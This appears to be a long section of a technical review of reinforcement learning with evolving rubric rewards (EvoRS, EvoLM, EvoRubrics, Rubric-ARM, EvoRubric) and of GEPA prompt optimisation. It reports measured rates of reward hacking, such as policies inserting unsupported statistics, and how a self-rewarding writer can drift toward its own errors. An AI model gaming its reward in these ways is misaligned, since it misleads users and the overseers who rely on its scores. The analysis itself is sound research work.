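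Hacking follows a different pattern. In writing, the fixed final reward cut the hacking rate from 13.8% to 5.4%, slightly below the rate with full EvoRS. A better reward was therefore enough to produce the whole reduction, and changing the reward during training added nothing. In roleplay, hacking and coverage failures were almost as common with the fixed final reward as with the starting reward, while full EvoRS reduced both. The experiments therefore support the claim that evolving rewards reduce hacking in roleplay, but they don't support it in writing.

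When only the criteria evolved, the hacking rate in writing was 6.0%, about the same as with full EvoRS. This fits poorly with the example of unsupported statistics, because hacking should have stayed high if new criteria could barely lower the reward for fabrication. However, the audit's total combines three kinds of hacking, so the result for fabrication alone might be different. The main evidence for changing more than the criteria is roleplay quality, where the criteria-only version scored 4.5 points lower than full EvoRS. It did slightly better on consistency and faithfulness to the character, but about 10 points worse on how human the characters seemed and on the quality of the storyline.

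Removing the ability to reject a revision lowered the roleplay score by 1.8 points, and removing the choice among several candidate revisions lowered it by 3.2. Neither change had much effect on writing quality. Without a choice of candidates, however, reward hacking in writing rose to 10.8%, so a less carefully revised reward lost much of the protection against hacking that the fixed final reward provided.

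Li and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive reward system fixed in advance can't replace the evolving one. However, they test only one fixed system, which, like the final rubric in *MetaRubric*, suits a policy late in training. The designer may have removed rules that the early policy needed. The same designer would produce a stronger fixed reward by running several rounds of diagnosis and replay on the untrained model's rollouts before training begins.

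The final graph also depends on the run that produced it. In one writing run, the graph had four steps by training step 25, while in another it had only one. The researchers report no repeated training runs for the ablations, so another final graph, or another run with the same graph, could give a different result. The 5.1-point roleplay gap between the fixed final reward and full EvoRS is large enough to take seriously, but the 0.7-point gap in writing could easily be noise.

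Even a reliable gap would not explain why changing the reward helps. The revisions may work because they correct the current policy's faults, or because the reward starts simple and becomes stricter during training. These explanations could be tested separately by training a fresh policy on the recorded sequence of graphs, changing graphs at the same steps but with no designer monitoring the policy.

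## Training the model that writes the criteria (EvoLM, EvoRubrics and related methods)

EvoRS takes its revisions from GPT-5.4, and MPO, OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu also rely on models that write criteria by following instructions and aren't trained further. If one of these models writes a useless criterion, its weights don't change, so it may write the same kind of criterion for the next prompt. Several methods published in 2026 therefore train the rubric writer as well as the policy.

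Training a model to write rubrics requires a way to reward it, and it isn't obvious how to score a rubric. Testing each rubric with its own training run would take far too much compute, so the methods use indirect signs of quality. EvoLM rewards the model when its rubric helps a weak judge tell two answers apart. EvoRubrics adds up four measures, two of which depend on rubrics written by human experts.

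### EvoLM's reward for telling answers apart

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses a single Qwen3-8B model, with different prompts, to answer questions and to write a rubric for each question without seeing any answers. The judge is a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose weights never change. It reads a question q, a rubric r and an answer a, and returns a score J(q, r, a) between 0 and 1.

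Suppose answer a⁺ is better than answer a⁻. A useful rubric leads the judge to score a⁺ higher. The researchers model the probability of the right ordering as σ(J(q, r, a⁺) − J(q, r, a⁻)), the same form as in the loss for a preference reward model, except that the standard is now a readable text. The writer ρ should then maximise

$$\mathbb E_{r\sim\rho}\big[\log\sigma\big(J(q,r,a^+)-J(q,r,a^-)\big)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

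The KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, here the untrained writer ρ_ref. In practice, Li and colleagues replace the logarithm with the plain difference in scores and add a reward for format:

$$R=0.7\,\big(J(q,r,a^+)-J(q,r,a^-)\big)+0.3\,F$$

F is 1 if the rubric has the structure the judge needs and 0 otherwise. A well-formed rubric that leads the judge to score the two answers 0.9 and 0.4 receives a reward of 0.65, while one that leads to equal scores receives 0.30. The writer produces a group of rubrics for each question, and GRPO updates the writer using their rewards.

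EvoLM pairs the policy's current answer with one from 20 to 100 training steps earlier and assumes that the newer answer is better, so it uses no human preference labels. Li and colleagues call this temporal contrast. They also describe two other ways to build pairs and call a mix of all three the default, but in their results they mark temporal contrast alone as the main setting, and the mix gave a worse policy. Training alternates between 50 steps for the policy, with the criteria writer held fixed, and 50 steps for the writer, although both sets of updates change the same weights.

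### What the trained writer learned to write

One question was about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria for it, such as using a correct method to find the maximum. After training, the model put 80% of the weight on one criterion, that the answer is 144. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters can check for that number even though it may not be able to check an argument about maximum areas.

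The same change shows up across 100 test prompts. The share of criteria that were just short labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9% for the untrained model to 0.3%, and the share that named specific values rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. The average criterion roughly doubled in length.

These habits violate the writer's prompt, which includes instructions to put one requirement in each criterion and not to assume any specific answer. The trained writer assumed the answer in the rectangle problem, and for a writing task it put the number of paragraphs, the titles and the separators into a single criterion. The reward favors criteria that separate answers and has no term for following those two instructions. Compound criteria are also risky with such a small judge, which may not check every part.

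A rubric that contains the answer also depends on its writer getting the mathematics right. Halfway through training, the main criterion for the rectangle problem described 144 as "the square of half the perimeter divided by 2", which could equally mean 288. The later version dropped that phrase, but the reward does not require the stated answer to be right.

### Comparison with prompted and frozen writers

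Li and colleagues trained policies for 500 steps each, using criteria from several sources, and tested the policies on twelve benchmarks, most of which have checkable answers. They tested the criteria separately on RewardBench 2, which measures how often a judge using them picks the preferred answer. In one comparison, they first trained the model that writes the criteria, then froze it while the policy learned. The table gives the better of two such runs. The fourth column gives the average without HumanEval+, a coding benchmark.

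| Source of the reward | RewardBench 2 | Average of 12 benchmarks | Without HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 45.5 |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 45.9 |
| Trained writer, then frozen | 46.0 | 68.3 | 67.2 | 35.1 |
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 42.2 |
| Preference reward model | 86.4 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 28.3 |

EvoLM has the highest average, 1.0 point above the frozen writer. Since both writers were trained, that difference is the best estimate of the gain from changing the writer during policy training. The paper's larger percentages are relative. For example, its 25.7% improvement over GPT-4.1 on RewardBench 2 is an increase from 36.6 to 46.0.

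Most of EvoLM's lead over GPT-4.1 comes from HumanEval+, where it scored 86.2 to GPT-4.1's 58.7. Without that test, the lead shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.3. Two versions of EvoLM that differed only in how they scored the writer's rubrics were also 14 points apart on HumanEval+, so a single result on that test is weak evidence. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended benchmark of the twelve, policies trained with either prompted writer did better than EvoLM's, even though open-ended answers are the main reason to use rubrics.

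The policy's average score may not be very sensitive to the quality of the rubrics. With a 0.6B judge, the rubrics identified the preferred answer on only 22.1% of RewardBench 2, but the policy still averaged 67.9. In another variant, where the rubric writer got no reward for format, only 23% of the rubrics were still well formed by the end, yet the policy averaged 69.5, slightly above the main result. The researchers don't report the untrained policy's average, so we can't tell how much of each score came from training.

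The preference reward model did far better than any rubric on RewardBench 2 but produced the worst policy. Li and colleagues attribute this to its standard staying fixed as the policy changes. However, the prompted writers' rubrics didn't adapt either, and policies trained on them scored 7 to 8 points higher. The failure therefore has more to do with this particular reward model, or with how the policy exploited it, than with keeping a standard fixed.

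Results with other models are mixed. Training the writer raised the average from 63.9 to 64.0 with OLMo-3-7B in both roles, and from 42.2 to 43.8 with Llama-3.1-8B. However, the Llama policy reached 46.9 with the writer from the Qwen experiment, which was stronger than the Llama writer but was no longer being trained.

### Updating writer and policy in every step (EvoRubrics)

*EvoRubrics* also builds the writer and the policy from one base model, but gives each its own adapter, a small set of added weights. Training changes only the adapters, so the two roles can develop separately. At every step, the policy writes four answers to a question and the writer produces four rubrics for it. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each answer with each rubric, for 16 scores in total. An answer's reward is its average score over the four rubrics, so a bad rubric affects only a quarter of the reward.

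The writer's reward for rubric j uses the same scores. With S_ij as the score of answer i under rubric j, it is

$$r_j=\tfrac14\Big[\mathrm{std}_i(S_{ij})+D_j+A_j+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(S(a_i',R^*)-S(a_i,R^*)\big)\Big]$$

The standard deviation rewards rubrics that spread out the answers' scores. A rubric that scores four answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 gets 0.22, and one that scores them all 0.8 gets 0. D rewards criteria that differ from one another in meaning. A is the judge's rating of how similar the rubric is to R*, a human-written rubric for the same question. The last part rewards the writer for the average improvement, as measured by R*, when the policy revises each of its M answers using the new rubric.

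The rubric writer is rewarded when the answers' scores differ, not when they are low, though the paper calls this adversarial. As the policy improves, the differences that an easy rubric can detect tend to disappear, so the writer has to find others. As in DR Tulu's buffer, a wide spread of scores doesn't necessarily reflect quality, so the human rubrics have to keep the writer's criteria relevant.

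The experiments used 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench for training and 1,000 hard ones for testing. Before the reinforcement learning, the policy learned to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, as percentages:

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Imitation only | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
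| Fixed human rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| OnlineRubrics | 8.0 | 38.7 | 23.7 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without human rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

RaR-Medicine is a medical test with model-written rubrics, and FollowBench measures how often an answer meets every constraint in an instruction. EvoRubrics scores highest on all three tests. With Qwen3-8B, its lead over fixed human rubrics on HealthBench Hard was smaller (42.3% versus 38.3%).

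Each policy was trained only once, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the answers in both training and evaluation, so there is no external evaluation of them. The baselines were also unstable. OnlineRubrics reached only 8.0% with the 4B model but 37.7% with the 8B model, which suggests that something went wrong in the smaller run. Training with EvoRubrics took 78% longer than training with fixed human rubrics.

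The researchers also froze the rubric writer while the policy kept learning. This still worked better than human rubrics on HealthBench Hard, but none of the reduced versions they tested scored above 34.5%. So part of the gain comes from having a model write fresh rubrics, even when that model isn't learning.

Two printed rubrics from the training show that the model that writes the criteria still had serious flaws. One was for a user's request for a short summary of the warning signs of a dangerous throat swelling. It takes away 7 points for listing specific signs such as stridor, a harsh sound when breathing in, and 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. The model seems to have penalized good advice by mistake. Its prompt asks for roughly equal numbers of positive and negative criteria, which may have encouraged the error.

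The other rubric concerns a request for systematic reviews of diets for children with ADHD. Its first ten weights are −8, 8, −6, 7, −7, 6, −5, 5, −4 and 4, the same sequence as in the example the writer is prompted to follow, so they can't reflect how much each criterion matters for this question. None of its eleven criteria rewards naming a review, though one rewards explaining how to find reviews.

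### Which model to update, and when

When two models learn from each other, each one's training target changes whenever the other is updated. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Rubric-ARM, a method that trains a rubric writer and a judge in turns. The training data are pairs of answers with preference labels. The writer produces a rubric, the judge uses it to pick one answer, and the pick earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label. The judge trains first, with one saved rubric per pair, while the writer stays fixed. Then the writer trains while the judge stays fixed, and the cycle repeats.

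Their argument for this order compares how noisy the two kinds of update are. Let p be the probability that the judge picks correctly with rubric r, and let u_j and u_r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the judge's and the writer's output. The variances of the two updates are

$$V_{\text{judge}}=p(1-p)\lVert u_j\rVert^2,\qquad V_{\text{writer}}=\mathbb E_r\big[p(1-p)\lVert u_r\rVert^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}_r(p\,u_r)$$

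The writer's update has an extra term because different rubrics give the judge different chances of being right. The judge's update has no such term while its rubric stays the same. Xu and colleagues prove that the writer's variance is larger, on the assumption that

$$\frac{\lVert u_r\rVert}{\lVert u_j\rVert}>\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+Cp}}$$

where C expresses the size of the extra term. If one squares this and multiplies it out, the result is the theorem's inequality, so the assumption does nearly all the work. They consider it mild because both models write texts of similar length. Even so, a noisier writer is a reason to give it a competent judge first, and doesn't show that taking turns works better than updating both at once.

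In the reported experiment, reversing the order to train the model that writes the criteria first lowered average accuracy over ten preference tests from 74.8 to 72.4, but about three-quarters of that drop came from a single test of precise instruction-following. There is no comparison with simultaneous updates, which alternation is meant to improve on.

Rubric-ARM gives a clear measure of what training adds to prompting. On the same ten tests, a prompted Qwen3-8B writer and judge averaged 58.9. An earlier pair trained only by imitating examples, Rubric-RM, averaged 70.1, and Rubric-ARM reached 74.8, so most of the gain came before any reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues kept the writer and judge fixed when they trained a policy. The policy's average rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 with the reward model RM-R1. This supports the claim that a better standard helps, but the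 experiment didn't test changing the standard while the policy learns.

RACE, from October 2026, addresses the related choice of which data should train each model, and when. The same data may not suit both. If the policy's current answers to a question are all equally good, comparing them teaches the policy nothing, but comparing them with its older answers can still teach the writer something. In EvoLM's tests, switching between training the writer and training the policy every 2 steps gave an average score of 67.9, every 50 steps 69.3 and every 100 steps 68.7. Pairing current answers with earlier ones that were much more recent or much older than usual lowered the score by less than a point. With one score per setting, these differences are too small to establish a best schedule.

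### A frozen checker for new criteria (EvoRubric)

EvoRubric, from Alibaba, is a separate method from EvoRubrics. In *EVORUBRIC*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) set out to train a writer without preference labels, known answers or human rubrics. One model again writes both the answers and the criteria. It writes eight answers to a question, then reads them with the existing criteria and proposes four sets of new criteria.

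A frozen copy of the model from before training checks each proposed criterion for errors, unsupported demands and repetition. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, applies the approved criteria to the answers. A set of criteria earns a higher reward if a larger share of its criteria passes the check, if more of them separate the answers, and if its scores correlate with those from the other three sets. Criteria from the set that agrees best with the others go into a memory that holds up to ten criteria for that question. The policy still earns reward from a fixed base rubric as well.

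Guan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the results, a model from a different family that had no part in training. They also averaged three training runs, which makes this the most dependable evaluation among these methods. The table shows Qwen3-8B on two medical benchmarks:

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 34.2 | 49.3 |
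| Fixed, written by the model | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| Fixed, written by experts | 41.8 | not reported |
| Evolving, frozen Qwen3-8B writer | 39.5 | 51.7 |
| Evolving, prompted GPT-4.1 writer | 42.3 | 52.9 |
| EvoRubric without a reward for the writer | 41.6 | 49.9 |
| EvoRubric | 45.1 | 53.8 |

Evolving criteria from an untrained writer were hardly better than fixed ones on HealthBench, worse on LLMEval-Med, and behind the experts' fixed rubrics. The gains came from training the writer. The last two rows differ only in the writer's reward, which added about 3.6 points on HealthBench and 3.8 on LLMEval-Med. Averaged over medicine, writing and science, the full method led the next best by 3.1 points with the 8B model and 2.1 with a 14B model.

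### When writer, judge and policy share a mistake

All of these rewards can rise while the standard gets worse. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. It makes that claim a criterion when it acts as the writer, and includes the claim in most of its answers when it acts as the policy. A judge with the same error gives credit for the claim, so the criterion separates answers that make it from those that don't. Agreement among the three roles adds no evidence for the claim, because it comes from one source.

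Temporal contrast adds a problem of its own. The policy learns to do whatever the current rubric rewards, so its newer answers will show more of it, and the writer then learns that whatever newer answers show more of is good. Take a writer that has begun to favour bulleted lists. After some training, the judge's scores for an older and a newer answer might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Criterion | Older answer | Newer answer | Writer's reward |
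|---|---|---|---|
| Uses bulleted lists | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| States the facts correctly | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.34 |

EvoLM's reward is higher for the criterion about lists because the policy has changed more in its use of lists. In the same way, the reward can reinforce any criterion that the policy learns to follow. The penalty for moving away from the untrained writer counteracts this, but its weight in the experiments was only 0.001.

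There is some evidence that EvoLM's standard didn't go badly wrong. Li and colleagues used two benchmarks to check whether EvoLM's rubrics ranked pairs of answers in the same order as rubrics written by human experts. EvoLM's rubrics agreed with the experts' on 58.4% of pairs for health questions and 59.3% for research questions, compared with 52.5% and 51.0% for prompted GPT-4.1. Guessing would give 50%, so EvoLM's rubrics did better than chance but were still far from matching the experts'.

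The rubrics scored 46.0 on RewardBench 2 when the writer and policy shared weights and 48.4 with two separate models, while the policy's average stayed the same. Li and colleagues suspect that a model with both roles writes criteria its own answers already meet.

EvoRubrics offers a more direct test, because the researchers also trained a version without human rubrics. In that version, the writer earns its last reward when a revised answer scores better under its own rubric. The policy still did well on HealthBench Hard, as the results table shows, but on RaR-Medicine and FollowBench it ended about 4 points below where its reinforcement learning had started. The version with human rubrics ended about 15 points above. The writer also became much better at ranking answers about safety and worse on instruction-following, which the researchers describe as drift toward the concerns of the medical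 training data. However, training on fixed human rubrics also lowered scores on the same two benchmarks, so narrow training data probably explains part of the decline.

Guan and colleagues provide the clearest record of drift. Three annotators read the criteria stored for 20 medical questions after each of four passes through the training data. Without the frozen checker, the share of invalid criteria rose from 12.1% to 39.1%. Many contradicted medical facts, and others demanded a particular length or style. With the checker, the share still rose, but only from 1.1% to 5.1%.

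The run without a checker still rewarded agreement between sets of criteria, but four sets from one model can agree because they contain the same error. Guan and colleagues write that "consensus itself does not establish correctness". The policy from that run scored 43.1 on HealthBench, far above the untrained model, but 47.8 on LLMEval-Med, slightly below it, so the damage was easy to miss from HealthBench alone.

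A frozen copy of the starting model can't drift, but it has all the blind spots that model had. It agreed with the annotators on 78.5% of its decisions. Whether a method can correct a shared mistake depends on what it brings in from outside:

| Method | Models that learn | Outside check on the standard |
|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | Writer and policy, same weights | Small frozen judge, no labels |
| EvoRubrics | Writer and policy, separate adapters | Human-written rubrics, larger judge |
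| EvoRubric | Writer and policy, same weights | Frozen starting model, larger judge from another family |
| Rubric-ARM | Writer and judge | Preference labels |

Rubric-ARM relies on preference labels that its writer and judge can't alter. Those labels can still reflect poor judgment, or cover answers unlike those a policy later learns to write. The human rubrics in EvoRubrics may also fit the policy's answers poorly, since the people who wrote them hadn't seen those answers. Temporal contrast uses pairs that always reflect the current policy, but the pairs depend on the standard they are supposed to test.

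Checkable task outcomes can avoid this trade-off because the check applies to whatever the policy does now. ARCO scores each step of an agent's work, ties those scores to the final outcome and includes a constraint against meaningless rubrics. Step scores are useful because the failure of a thirty-step task doesn't show which step was at fault. The constraint matters because the model writing the rubrics could otherwise match the outcome without evaluating anything, for example by giving every step of a successful attempt full marks. Essays and most medical advice have no checkable outcomes of this kind. They also lack true answers, a few of which were enough to stabilise a fixed judge in the arithmetic experiments.

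Human judgment remains the most independent check on open-ended answers, and among the work covered here, only Guan and colleagues had people compare the trained policies' answers. On 50 medical questions, annotators preferred EvoRubric's answer overall in 42% of cases and that of the policy trained with a frozen Qwen3-8B writer in 28%, with the rest tied. The advantage came mostly from shorter and more relevant answers. On factual correctness, EvoRubric won 40% of comparisons and lost 38%, so training the writer did not make the answers noticeably more accurate.

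## Evolving prompts while the model's weights stay fixed (GEPA)

The methods described so far change the standard used to score the policy's answers. GEPA keeps both that standard and the policy's weights fixed and rewrites the policy's prompt, so any improvement has to come from the new prompt. This makes it a natural alternative to GRPO, which changes the weights and keeps the prompt fixed. GEPA beat GRPO on five of six tasks in the paper that introduced it, but results in later tests have been more mixed.

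### Early searches over prompts

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from 2022, gives a language model some solved examples of a task and asks for instructions that would produce those answers. It tests the proposed instructions and keeps the ones that score best. Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues point out in *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) that APE scores each prompt but doesn't diagnose why one did better than another.

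EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder introduced evolutionary algorithms to prompt optimization, as *Reflective Prompt* (Zhuravlev, Khairullin and colleagues, 2025) describes. EvoPrompt keeps a population of prompts and picks two parents, favouring those with high scores. A language model combines the parents and then alters the result. Promptbreeder evolves its prompts along with the instructions for altering them, such as a suggested style of thinking.

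### Reflection in place of mutation

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) bases each change to a prompt on a record of what the current prompt got right and wrong. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. The paper came out in July 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. GEPA can optimise systems that call a language model several times with a different prompt for each call. One of the test systems answers questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It searches, summarises what it finds, writes a new search query and eventually answers the question.

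Each round starts from an existing candidate, which at first is the developers' own prompt. GEPA runs the system on three training tasks and records the inputs, reasoning, outputs and scores. The scoring program adds written feedback where it can. For the Wikipedia questions, it lists the relevant documents the system has not yet found.

A language model then reads this record alongside the current prompt and writes a new prompt for one of the calls. It is told to include facts about the task that the policy may not otherwise have, and any strategy that seems to generalise. This step, called reflection, replaces random mutation. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same three tasks and discards it if the score doesn't improve. Otherwise, it scores the prompt on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation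 score.

The starting prompt for the second search query was one line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 mini explains that the query should look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

Validation uses most of the rollouts. With 300 validation questions, GEPA uses 300 rollouts for the starting prompt and about 306 for each revision it accepts. The budget for this task was 6,871 rollouts, enough for at most 21 accepted revisions.

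### Prompts that are best on at least one example

GEPA chooses which prompt to revise next by its scores on individual validation examples. Take three prompts and four problems, with invented scores:

| Prompt | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

B ties for the best score on problems 1 and 2, but GEPA excludes it because A does at least as well on every problem and better on problem 3. C remains a candidate despite its lower average because it alone solves problem 4. GEPA randomly picks A or C to revise, with probability proportional to the number of problems on which each has the best score: 3/4 for A and 1/4 for C. If the search ended here, GEPA would return A.

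C may contain an instruction that A lacks, and a search that always revised A might never find it. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on four tasks with Qwen3-8B. Always revising the prompt with the best average raised the score by 6.1 points, keeping the best four prompts raised it by 5.1, and GEPA's rule raised it by 12.4. A weakness of the rule is that a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. C might have solved problem 4 by luck, and a single success is enough to keep it as a candidate for revision.

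GEPA has an optional step, Merge, that resembles genetic recombination. If two candidates have improved the prompts for different calls, Merge creates a new candidate with the improved prompt for each call. Adding Merge raised the average score over six tasks from 65.2 to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 with Qwen3-8B.

### The comparison with GRPO and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO and with MIPROv2, a prompt optimiser that searches over combinations of instructions and solved examples. They set GEPA's budget to match MIPROv2's to within about 10%. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for every task. These are the test scores for Qwen3-8B:

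| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding documents to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
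| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA needed between 243 and 1,179 rollouts to match GRPO's best validation score. GRPO was not run on GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights are not public. GEPA raised that model's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7.

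Some of GEPA's leads over GRPO are small. On LiveBench-Math, the lead is less than one problem out of about 123. On AIME, GRPO leads by nine correct answers out of 150, from 30 problems attempted five times each. HotpotQA contributes most to GEPA's average lead over GRPO, which falls from 5.9 points to 3.3 without it.

### What "outperforms reinforcement learning" means here

GEPA outperformed GRPO with less than a third as many rollouts, even though GEPA's count includes validation and GRPO's doesn't. But GRPO's 24,000 rollouts are a modest amount for reinforcement learning. According to the paper, recent work with GRPO has used up to hundreds of thousands. The result shows that GEPA learns more from a few thousand rollouts, but not which method would do better with ample training.

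GRPO's set-up may also have held it back. In the main comparison, it trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. The run had 500 steps of 48 rollouts each, and gradients accumulated for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps, the weights changed only 25 times, which might explain why training improved the HotpotQA score by just one point. The researchers tried several learning rates and other settings by hand. They also ran GRPO on all the model's weights and found a similar gap, but only on a simplified version of HoVer.

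The two methods also learned from different information. When a search misses a document, GEPA's reflecting model can read which document it was, whereas GRPO gets only a lower score. Agrawal and colleagues see this as a main advantage of learning through language, and it is one wherever such feedback exists. But because GEPA had more detailed feedback, the experiment can't show that changing prompts is better than changing weights. The largest gains came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where one sentence can explain what the next search is for. GRPO did better on AIME, whose competition math problems are less likely to depend on a missing instruction of this kind.

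GEPA can be combined with reinforcement learning. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), a policy trained with reinforcement learning scored 16.4% on hard HoVer problems, and running GEPA on the trained policy raised this to 19.3%. A form of joint training that alternated between prompt and weight updates reached 21.2%.

Prompts written for one model can also improve another. GPT-4.1 mini gained 9.0 points on average from the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B, more than it gained from MIPROv2 prompts written for it. However, the model has to process a long prompt every time it is used, while training the weights doesn't add this processing.

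### How much the reflection contributes

GEPA writes prompts by reflecting on results, and it tests many prompts and keeps the good ones. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) measured how well testing and selection work without reflection. Its control, based on APE, shows a model a few random solved examples, asks for a prompt and keeps the new prompt if it beats the best one so far on a validation set. It doesn't use failures or revise earlier prompts.

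With GPT-4.1 mini, the control matched GEPA's average over the same six tasks, using 1,761 rollouts on average instead of 3,936 and costing $7.70 instead of $11.34. GEPA was 6 points better on HotpotQA and led on LiveBench-Math, while the control did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. Each method used a single random seed, and the control's first run on HoVer was weak, so Chen reported a run with a much larger budget of 7,068 rollouts.

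In Chen's re-run with Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score from 51.1 to 62.5, which supports the original claim that it works. The re-run also casts doubt on the original mathematics scores. With no optimisation, the model scored 47.3% on AIME-2025, well above the 38.0% that GRPO reached in the original paper. Something other than the prompt or the training, perhaps the generation settings, affected scores on this test more than either method did.

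Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, looked more closely at the reflection step. They used a search inspired by GEPA, with Qwen3.5-9B both answering the questions and rewriting the prompt, and compared nine strategies on five datasets. The strategies differed mainly in which of the policy's answers the rewriting model saw and in how the search chose among the new prompts. The table shows the change in test score for four of them, in percentage points:

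| What the rewriting model sees | LiveBench-Math | OlympiadBench | GPQA | HotpotQA | IFBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only failures | +33.7 | +7.6 | −3.1 | −0.7 | +2.3 | +8.0 |
| Failures and successes in near-equal numbers | +28.2 | +6.2 | −2.7 | −0.7 | +6.2 | +7.5 |
| A random mix | +13.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +2.5 | +3.6 |
| No examples, but new prompts must pass a test on three | +12.2 | +5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 | +6.5 | +4.5 |

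Showing only failures worked best on average, almost entirely because of LiveBench-Math. Without that dataset, its average gain is 1.5 points, less than the 2.5 points from writing prompts with no examples. Part of the large gain on LiveBench-Math may come from more answers finishing within the length limit, because the experiment counted any answer that reached the limit as a failure. Every strategy in the table lowered the score on the science questions in GPQA.

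The version without examples resembles Chen's control, and its results support the same conclusion. When it also skipped the three-example test, its average gain fell to 1.4 points. Much of the benefit therefore comes from measuring new prompts, even when the model writing them has seen no evidence. Zhou and Cheng ran each search once and gave every strategy the same number of rounds, although some strategies used more model calls per round.

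More detailed feedback doesn't always help either. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) compared simple and rich feedback in GEPA, using the same rollout budget for both. On one task, both levelled off at about the same score. On the other, rich feedback finished at roughly 0.56, compared with 0.69 for simple feedback. The choice of training tasks may matter more. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) uses part of its budget to find informative tasks and useful examples of success. With the same budget, it beat plain GEPA in seven of eight comparisons, by about 10 points on average.

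### Tasks on which GEPA gains little or loses

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran the official GEPA software with two newer models. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B. On HotpotQA, GEPA didn't improve either model, and with Qwen it returned the starting prompt unchanged. This doesn't really contradict the original HotpotQA result, because Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that included the two it needed, so there was no search query for a better prompt to improve.

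They also explain how a useless revision can look like progress. Suppose a search compares k candidates with the starting prompt on the same n validation examples and none of them is really better. Chance alone will still make the best of them look better by about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences in score between candidate and starting prompt across examples. In the DeepSeek run on HotpotQA, n was 100, k was 9 and σ was 0.181, which gives 3.8 points. GEPA's best candidate had gained only 1.3 points on the validation set, and on new questions it scored 0.8 points below the starting prompt, a difference too small to be significant. The formula is a rough guide, because it treats the candidates as independent when GEPA derives them from one another. A larger validation set reduces the problem but uses up more of the budget.

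Vassilyev and colleagues reported the steepest losses, on AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps. GEPA scored below the starting prompt in three of four settings, with the worst falling from 75.8% to 66.7%. On their other two benchmarks, it gained between 3.3 and 9.3 points. The researchers were promoting a rival method and ran GEPA at its lightest preset, which they judged closest to their own budget. For AppWorld, GEPA chose between prompts using only 56 validation tasks, so an unlucky choice is a plausible cause of the losses.

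GEPA works especially poorly with very small budgets. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), which also proposes a competing method, tested GEPA with 250 calls per run and found that it returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of 105 runs. For the study's main model, the rate was 71% with 250 calls and 5% with 1,000.

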